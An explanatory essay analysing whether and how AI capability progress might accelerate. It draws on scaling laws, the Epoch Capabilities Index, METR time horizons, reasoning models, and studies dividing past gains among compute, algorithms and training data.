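# Where the next large jump in AI capability will come from, and who leads

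## What counts as an inflection point, and what goes into a model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer sets the parameters by training the model on text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Developers have improved these models quickly since about 2020 by using more computing power and more data, and by doing a lot of research into better methods. Researchers disagree about which of these will bring the next large jump. The answer affects who leads, because the laboratory with the most chips may not have the best data or ideas.

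Part of the disagreement is about what "inflection point" means. People use the term when one model scores far above its predecessors, when progress as a whole speeds up, or when models can do a kind of work they couldn't do before. Any of these can happen without the others, and only a change in the speed of progress fits the mathematical sense of the term. Here, an inflection point means a lasting change in the rate at which measured capability rises. To recognise one, a forecaster needs a measure of capability and some account of what drives it.

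### How developers build a model

The first stage of building a model is pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a piece of text, roughly three quarters of a word) across trillions of examples. Most of its knowledge about the world comes from this stage. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, for instance when its code runs correctly or its answer to a maths problem matches the known one. Once people are using the model, its parameters normally stay fixed, but a developer can still improve its answers with more inference compute, by letting it reason at greater length or make many attempts in parallel.

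Each stage draws on compute, data and methods. Data means text for pre-training and checkable tasks for reinforcement learning. Methods cover everything from the design of the network to the way engineers filter their text. Compute is the easiest to count. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a simple rule gives the amount that pre-training takes:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token, about two for the model to make its prediction and about four for the training program to work out how to correct it. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch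 AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, calculates its training compute as 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

What that compute buys follows a regular pattern, which DeepMind researchers put in this form in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the error from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the error from training on too little text. Researchers find the constants A, B, a and b by training many smaller models and fitting the curve.

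Under this formula, a developer who enlarges the model without adding text soon gains little, because B/D^b stays the same. If parameters and text grow together, returns diminish smoothly. Suppose both exponents are 0.3, a round value near the published fits. With the best split of the compute budget, N and D then each grow with the square root of C, and the removable part of the loss falls as C^−0.15. Ten times the compute cuts it by 29%, and a hundred times cuts it in half. Nothing in the formula produces a sudden jump or halt, but it predicts loss, not the abilities people buy a model for.

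### How researchers measure capability

Individual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are poor instruments for long trends. An easy one puts all current models near 100%, and a hard one leaves older models at zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched 38 of them together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They borrowed the idea from the statistics of school examinations, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model gets a capability θ, and every benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, such that

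expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

A model whose capability θ equals the difficulty d scores 50%. The slope s determines how fast scores rise around that point. A computer then searches for the values of θ, d and s that best fit all the scores at once.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to a growing set of results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the scale is arbitrary and is set by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). It also compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so a linear rise in the index over the years is an empirical finding.

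The index is less reliable for the most capable models. A model qualifies only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, so harder benchmarks are needed as models improve. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has yet scored well enough on them to allow a precise estimate. A single score also hides how models differ across subjects. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ*. High scores do not guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real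 work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, measures capability in a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at about 14 hours for 50% success but only one hour for 80%. Horizons grow exponentially, so analysts plot their logarithm. On that scale they track the ECI fairly well. When the index was launched,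 a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

The horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. Long tasks are also scarce. Todd gives the longest in the suite as 30 hours, so his guess of around 40 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was an extrapolation beyond the suite's range. Estimates were already uncertain for much shorter horizons. On the older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225. METR also measures only some releases, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cites limited capacity as the reason.

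### Why steady exponential growth gives a straight line

Ho and colleagues link the inputs to the index with one equation. Among models that share a training recipe, capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

θ = k ln C + q

The constant k measures how much capability a given multiple of compute adds, and q is the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an estimate for k of 0.168 on the paper's own scale. When that scale is converted to the ECI using the two models that anchor the index, a tenfold increase in compute adds about nine points, though k is uncertain enough that six or eleven would also be defensible.

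Better methods raise q, which has the same effect as multiplying C by some factor. That factor is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. Forecasters can use it to combine progress from chips and from ideas in a single measure.

If effective compute grows by a constant factor g every year, then after t years it has grown by a factor of g^t. The logarithm of that is t ln g, so the index gains k ln g points every year. Steady exponential growth in effective compute therefore produces a straight line in the index. A developer who spends five times as much on each year's model as on the last is only keeping the slope of that line constant.

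Bending the line upward takes much more. If compute grows roughly 5× a year and efficiency roughly 3× (estimates for efficiency range from almost no gain to 50×), effective compute grows 15× a year. Doubling the slope means doubling ln g, where g is the annual growth factor of effective compute, so g has to rise from 15 to 15², or 225. If compute still grows 5× a year, efficiency has to grow 45× a year.

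| Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute | Slope relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 1.00 |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 1.26 |
| 10× | 3× | 30× | 1.26 |
| 5× | 45× | 225× | 2.00 |
| none | 3× | 3× | 0.41 |

Doubling the growth factor of either input makes the line only a quarter steeper, which would be hard to spot in noisy data. A one-time gain, such as a giant new data centre or a new technique that brings a tenfold saving, raises the line by about nine points but doesn't change its slope.

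So a lasting change of slope needs an input that grows persistently faster than before, or a new input that the old sum did not include. AI systems that do AI research are one candidate for the faster growth. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news item, reports that METR found such systems roughly double the pace of progress inside Anthropic. This need for faster or new inputs holds only if k is fixed, as the equation assumes. Some methods may save a larger share of compute the more compute a developer uses, and such scale-dependent improvements would steepen the line even if the inputs kept growing at the same rate. Ho and colleagues did not have the data to test for this.

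### A strong model, a new kind of task

A single release is weak evidence of a change in trend, as Claude Mythos Preview showed in the spring of 2026. Todd writes that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, the model made about six months of progress in two. He considered four explanations: a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after a period behind the trend; an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company could not repeat each time (the model cost about five times as much to use); general skills that make all long tasks easier; and AI making researchers much more productive. He thought the first two were most likely, and neither would change the slope of the trend. Outside estimates on Epoch AI's index put Mythos on trend anyway.

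Later models give him some support. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. Extended to early September 2026, the line reaches 165.3, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The comparison is rough because each new batch of results shifts old scores a little. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 161 to 162 between the two analyses. For 3 December 2026, the same line gives 168.8, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0. A model would have to score above 175 to stand out from the trend, and even then it would take several more to show that the slope had changed.

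New kinds of task are easier to notice but harder to interpret. In April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates would take an engineer weeks. Anthropic says, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, that Claude Fable 5.2 later directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop. These are large practical changes, but steady progress would also produce them. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points, which takes eleven months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Someone watching only that benchmark would see models go from mostly failing to mostly passing within a year, even though progress had not accelerated.

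### Reasoning models as a past inflection

The best-documented change in the rate of AI progress came with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They used large-scale reinforcement learning and extra inference compute, both of which had played little part until then.

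DeepSeek's models show how much difference this could make. In January 2025 the company released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the pre-trained core of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all, 18% more than the 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3. At nine points per tenfold increase in compute, that should have added less than one point to the index. R1 actually scored nearly seven points higher, at 139.7 against 133.1, and the 90% intervals of the two scores do not overlap. Most of the gain must have come from the new method and from the longer answers, which use extra compute that the training figures don't include.

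One pair of models cannot establish a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for one in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several sets of maths problems, and an index built from WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date and scored its predictions for later models, chiefly those from the next six months. Then they moved the window forward by one observation and repeated the test. The results were much the same across four ways of choosing the data points.

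Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. There was a jump between the lines, and the one for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study gives stronger evidence of acceleration than of any particular shape.

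WeirdML was the only measure that a single straight line fitted best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real bend could have been missed. The three measures that did bend lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. They are also not fully independent, since the maths index and the ECI both draw on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. These data cannot show whether progress sped up as much in areas such as legal advice or scientific judgement.

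In an earlier analysis, with data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that two joined lines fit the ECI best when they meet on 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. The date looks odd at first because it is five months before the first reasoning model was released. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it also ends before that release.

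The break most likely falls in April because the method requires the two lines to meet, so it cannot represent a jump. If scores jump in September and then rise faster, the steeper line, extended backwards, crosses the old one some months earlier. In Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the separate lines are almost five points apart when o1-mini appears and cross in about February 2024. The April date is therefore compatible with reasoning models as the cause, although something earlier may also have contributed.

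The case that progress accelerated in 2024 is good mainly because the faster pace has lasted. By September 2026 the frontier had risen at a steady 14 points a year for nearly two years, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The statistical evidence is weaker. The December analysis rests on only 17 record-setting models. When the analysts redrew the sample 2,000 times, two trend lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily they penalised the extra complexity, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Ho and colleagues, using a similar method, found a 1.95-fold acceleration from about April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold they had set. When they ran their detector on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly found one 38% of the time.

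The faster growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute budget, spending on it can grow far faster than the budget for a few years, but after that it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The ECI showed no such slowdown by September 2026.

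## How past progress divides between compute, data and algorithms

Compute is easier to measure than data or algorithms, so researchers estimate how much of a rise in capability the extra compute explains and call the rest algorithmic progress. This name is misleading because the rest also includes gains from better training data.

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study of hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the study found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, or 22,000 over the whole period. Developers increased compute itself about ten-million-fold over roughly the same years. Efficiency therefore supplied a little under 40% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic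 scale.

Some laboratories have better methods than others at any given date, but the calculation assumes they are all equally good. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower as a result. One of the researchers who made the original estimate calls this objection potentially devastating in a newsletter post for Epoch AI. The estimate also does not show which inventions saved the compute.

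### Many small savings and two large ones

To find the inventions behind the 22,000×, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT started with a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The components included the way the network represents word order, the step that keeps its internal numbers in a stable range, and the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters during training. For each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No single replacement doubled the compute needed.

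The savings also overlap. The separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer, multiply to 21.7×, but a model with all the improvements saved only 7.9× relative to an LSTM, the standard design before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Published estimates for improvements the team did not test are about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens, and 3× for better data. Multiplying these by 7.9× gives about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

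Those measurements came from very small models, so the team checked whether the savings grow with scale. They trained LSTMs, Transformers in the style of 2017 and modern Transformers, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and fitted the same kind of curve to each family:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. The fitted exponent α is 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two Transformers improve at almost the same rate as compute grows, so the components added since 2017 save roughly the same share of compute at any scale.

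The LSTM improves more slowly with compute than the older Transformer. To match an older Transformer that used compute C, it needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The Transformer's advantage, which is the ratio of the two amounts, therefore grows as C^0.33 and roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. By extrapolation, the advantage is 77× at 2017 compute budgets and about 1,300× at 2023 budgets, provided that developers split the compute well between parameters and text.

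Developers may not at first have divided compute well between model size and training data. In 2020 an influential study by Kaplan and colleagues recommended enlarging the model much faster than its training data, with parameters growing in proportion to C^0.73 and data to C^0.27, where C is training compute. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow at about the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a model that followed the 2020 advice used about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 times at 10²⁴. For many models, outsiders don't know whether developers followed that advice.

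At 2023 compute levels the pieces combine as follows. The savings multiply, so the shares are shares of the logarithm.

| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 split of compute | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing of parameters and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

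The total corresponds to 2.1× a year but is still smaller than the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data, which the table leaves out, might explain the gap.

The exact total is unreliable. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and reaching 2023 budgets requires extrapolating the LSTM curve across about five orders of magnitude of compute. With the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would fall to 485× if the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860× if it were 25% larger. Few researchers have tuned LSTMs at scale, and better tuning might narrow the gap. However, the two large changes account for most of the total in every variant the team tried.

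The share Gundlach and colleagues give to scale-dependent improvements as a group could be too low. They counted a constant 2× saving from mixture-of-experts models, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies in which the saving keeps growing with compute. One found a saving of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

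### Old ideas that keep paying

Scale dependence complicates the idea of a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines that developers adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, an analyst who compared each year's models with LSTMs would report efficiency gains of about 39% a year, even though the algorithms had not changed since 2018.

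Gundlach and colleagues quantify the same effect. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency compared with an LSTM, but has no yearly gain compared with ordinary Transformers, assuming a constant 2× saving over them.

Some of the 22,000× therefore came from growth in compute, which increased the gain from an old idea. Someone who trained only small models would have seen far less of it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress yielded perhaps 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have delivered through cheaper hardware in the same time. Forethought uses a higher extrapolation for larger budgets, 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, and notes that the gain would have been only 155× if developers had kept every training run at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead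 of about every 7, and most of even that slower progress comes from the Transformer.

Forecasts based on effective compute usually treat compute and efficiency as independent. If many efficiency gains appear only at large scale, a slowdown in compute growth would slow efficiency gains too. Good ideas would also be harder to find, because a method that helps at 10²⁶ FLOP may look mediocre, or even harmful, in the small experiments researchers use to screen ideas.

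Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably follows the same pattern, because a model learns from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, and small models succeed too rarely on hard tasks. Nobody has confirmed this with a clean measurement, which is difficult to design because of the many earlier stages of training.

### How much of the frontier's progress came from compute

Instead of rebuilding old models, researchers can compare the ones that companies released. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Their regression equation is

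ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is that score in log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero and equal steps correspond to smaller changes in the percentage near 0% and 100%. C is training compute. δ depends on the release period and captures progress that all developers share. ν depends on the developer and captures its "secret sauce", meaning private methods, data and engineering skill. ε captures whatever is particular to one model.

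The estimate for β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other term by β converts it into an equivalent increase in compute, measured in powers of ten. For the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, δ is 0.69 higher than for the first, from October 2022 to September 2023. Shared progress between the two periods was therefore worth 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times as much compute. Measured between the midpoints of the periods, that is roughly 3.4× a year, close to the 2024 estimate. However, δ is already 0.70 for the middle period, so the estimates show no further improvement in shared efficiency after that.

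Compute efficiency varies much more between developers than between time periods. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek needed 2.3 times less compute to reach the same score and Microsoft needed about 60 times less. The largest gap in the data is 61×. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

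Mertens and colleagues nevertheless attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. By their figures, compute grew by a factor of 10^3.7, or about 5,000. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, that gives 2.9. Shared progress, equivalent to 7.5× more compute (0.88 powers of ten), gives another 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta adds 0.3.

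Those contributions sum to 3.9, well above the actual gain, and the model-specific term of −1.3 accounts for the difference. That term is equivalent to losing more than 40× in compute, so GPT-4.5 either used its compute very inefficiently or used much less than the regression assumes. OpenAI has not published the amount of compute, and Mertens and colleagues used an outside website's estimate. If the true amount were a tenth of that estimate, compute would contribute 2.1 and the unexplained loss would shrink to 0.5.

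The paper repeats the analysis without such outside estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best final model, and again concludes that compute matters most. But it assigns DeepSeek-V3 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate. That number matches the result of applying the formula C = 6ND to all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek-V3 used only four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At the same β, that accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds difference between their scores, and better methods and data would have to account for the rest. This check is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the sample would also change β, but it is enough to make the 80–90% figure doubtful.

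The study has other limits. Its data end in March 2025, and it depends on one main benchmark, although a second analysis with hard mathematics problems gave similar results and a shared gain of 11×. It calculates compute from parameters and training tokens, so it omits the compute behind any teacher model and the inference compute of reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models for that reason. Including them makes progress at the frontier appear less dependent on compute, though compute remains the largest factor.

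The same data allow a weak test of scale dependence, because β would have risen if methods had become better at using scale. The estimates rise from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the margin of error is wider than the change. The test starts in late 2022, so it does not cover the earlier switch to the Transformer.

### Catching up is cheaper than going first

Far below the frontier, most progress has come from efficiency. Among major developers, the least compute used to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold between Google's Flan UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute the 50-fold fall about equally to shared progress and to the developers' own methods.

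To turn this kind of catch-up into a yearly rate, a forecaster can choose a score, find the first model that reached it, mark each later model that reached it with less compute, and fit a line through the points. For models from 2023 to 2025, scored on an index of ten benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis, the compute needed to reach a given score falls by 16× a year on the median line and by 57× on a weighted average of the lines. Individual lines range from 2× to 30,000× a year, but Epoch AI treats the most extreme values as obvious outliers that result from fitting lines to a handful of models.

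Two of those models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, probably used a lot of compute for their capabilities, so the next model to match either one looks extremely efficient. Leaving both out lowers the weighted average only from 57× to 44×, and the median stays at 16×. Models missing from the data are a bigger concern. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, which would flatten that line, but there was no good estimate of its compute.

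Even a perfect measurement of catch-up would overstate how fast better methods move the frontier, because followers have advantages that leaders lack. A follower can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the large model's compute is not counted in the follower's total. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute. Followers also know that the goal is reachable, and they have had more time to tune their models to the benchmarks.

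Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency gains at the frontier, excluding distilled models. They used the relation between compute and capability within three generations of Llama models to remove the effect of compute from the best models' scores. The remainder, a quality term q, rose by 0.297 a year on their scale. Dividing this by k, the increase in score per unit of log compute (0.168), and taking the exponential gives an efficiency gain of about 6× a year. The uncertainty comes mostly from k. The first two Llama generations give 5× and 4×, but Llama 3.1 gives 20× because its larger versions gained less from their extra compute, so the method attributes more of the industry's progress to efficiency. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable raises the central estimate to 9×.

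| Estimate | Models from | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study led by Ho | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training, without data | 2.1× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Gains that all developers share | about 3.4× |
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | The most capable models | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Cheapest model at each score | 2023–2025 | Catch-up | 16× or 57× |

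Epoch AI's newsletter post gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including reinforcement learning, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, but cautions that the number might change from one day to the next. As a simple check, the post compares GPT-3 (2020) with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, and the newer model's much higher score on a general knowledge test implies 2× to 5× a year. "Several times a year" is about as much as the evidence supports for how fast the best models would improve on a fixed budget, and the figures above 15× measure something else.

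### How much of it is better data

If efficiency grew 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. According to Epoch AI's post, this is hard to reconcile with the two models' designs, which do not look nearly that different. One possible explanation is that the efficiency gains depend on scale. Another is that most of the improvement came from the data, an argument the post credits to Beren Millidge.

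Early developers trained on web pages with little selection. Developers now filter the pages heavily, choose the mixture of subjects, and add synthetic text, written by other models, for the tasks they want the model to perform. The amount they spend on data suggests that it helps. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. Better data barely shows in a description of the network, and an analysis that counts only FLOP and dates will record its effect as algorithmic progress. Some of that effect may also be closer to benchmark preparation than to general ability, since developers choose data with the benchmarks in mind.

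The direct test is to combine old methods with new data and new methods with old data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did this with a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger set filtered with a trained classifier. They trained each model with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored it on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss depends on the text and would not have been a fair measure.

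Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains overlap considerably when measured in compute. The newest recipe on the newest data gained 1.57× a year over the 2019 combination, or about 15× in all, whereas the separate gains multiply to 44×. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined architectural changes. Combining published "compute multipliers" will therefore probably overestimate progress.

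Byrnes had guessed at a similar division several months earlier. He sorted progress since 2018 into changes to the core learning algorithm, techniques that reduce the compute needed for long inputs, engineering that gets more out of a given chip, better data, and new abilities, such as reasoning, that aren't just efficiency gains. He estimated that changes to the core algorithm, excluding the Transformer, contributed less than 10× over the whole period, or about 30% a year. Patel and Han measured 24% for recipes.

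Byrnes tried his categories on nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this drop combines 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. He wrote the essay quickly and says he has no experience of training language models, so the split is only a plausible account. Still, his figures for data and algorithms are close to what Patel and Han later measured from the same starting point.

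Byrnes is also right that engineering gains are easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then works its way back to 60%. Its engineers have achieved a 1.5× improvement, but overall the company has only bought more compute and uses it as well as before. A forecaster who multiplies the growth in chips by 1.5 therefore counts the same gain twice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year, but he did not publish a breakdown, so whether his figure includes such gains is speculation.

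Data's share of progress at the frontier is less certain than Patel and Han's title implies. Their largest runs used several hundred thousand times less compute than DeepSeek-V3. Filtering helps small models most, because poor text takes up some of their limited capacity. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, claims that the benefit shrinks as compute grows, until not filtering at all works best. A larger comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, found most older web collections within a factor of three of one another, though it claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection.

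The experiment also undervalues methods that only matter in large runs. Much research on networks has gone into keeping training stable across thousands of chips, and without it developers could not have used the compute they bought. On the data side, however, Patel and Han left out synthetic data and material from paid experts, which are probably the most valuable data laboratories now have.

Nearly all of these measurements exclude reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it required much more inference compute. That gain came from both methods and data, because reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI also points out in its post that models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain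 that improvement, but scale-dependent methods cannot, because they help only when compute grows.

The older estimates do not show that data progress has a limit. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment were selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and filtering cannot keep improving a fixed stock of text indefinitely. Data progress will continue at past rates only if laboratories can keep producing or buying new data worth training on.

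## More compute and more data for pre-training

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained each generation of GPT with about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. The simplest prediction is that the next jump will come from some developer making another hundredfold increase. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Most of this growth came from higher spending. The cost of a run rises 3.5× a year, while a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier.

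Training compute has grown more slowly for the best models than for the largest ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At nine index points per tenfold increase in compute, that growth contributed under two points a year. Growth of 5× a year would contribute about six points a year. If the best models returned to that rate and everything else kept improving at its current pace, the index would gain four or five points a year on top of its recent 14, or about a third more. That would count as an inflection point if developers could sustain it.

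### The evidence from GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The main evidence against this plan is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and many people found disappointing. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the Transformer newsletter, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) offers two explanations that fit the public evidence. OpenAI may have run short of reasonably good text, or more pre-training may bring little even when the text is good. The essay also notes that reinforcement learning confounds comparisons between GPT-4.5 and smaller models. GPT-4.5 was substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, but unlike the smaller models, it had probably not had much effective reinforcement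 learning, which is awkward to do on such a large model.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains the choice with illustrative figures. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent a hundred times as much on pre-training as on everything after it, say $200 million and $2 million. New reinforcement learning methods let them reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million afterwards. OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on a large model take longer and cost more, good training tasks were scarce, and competitors were close behind.

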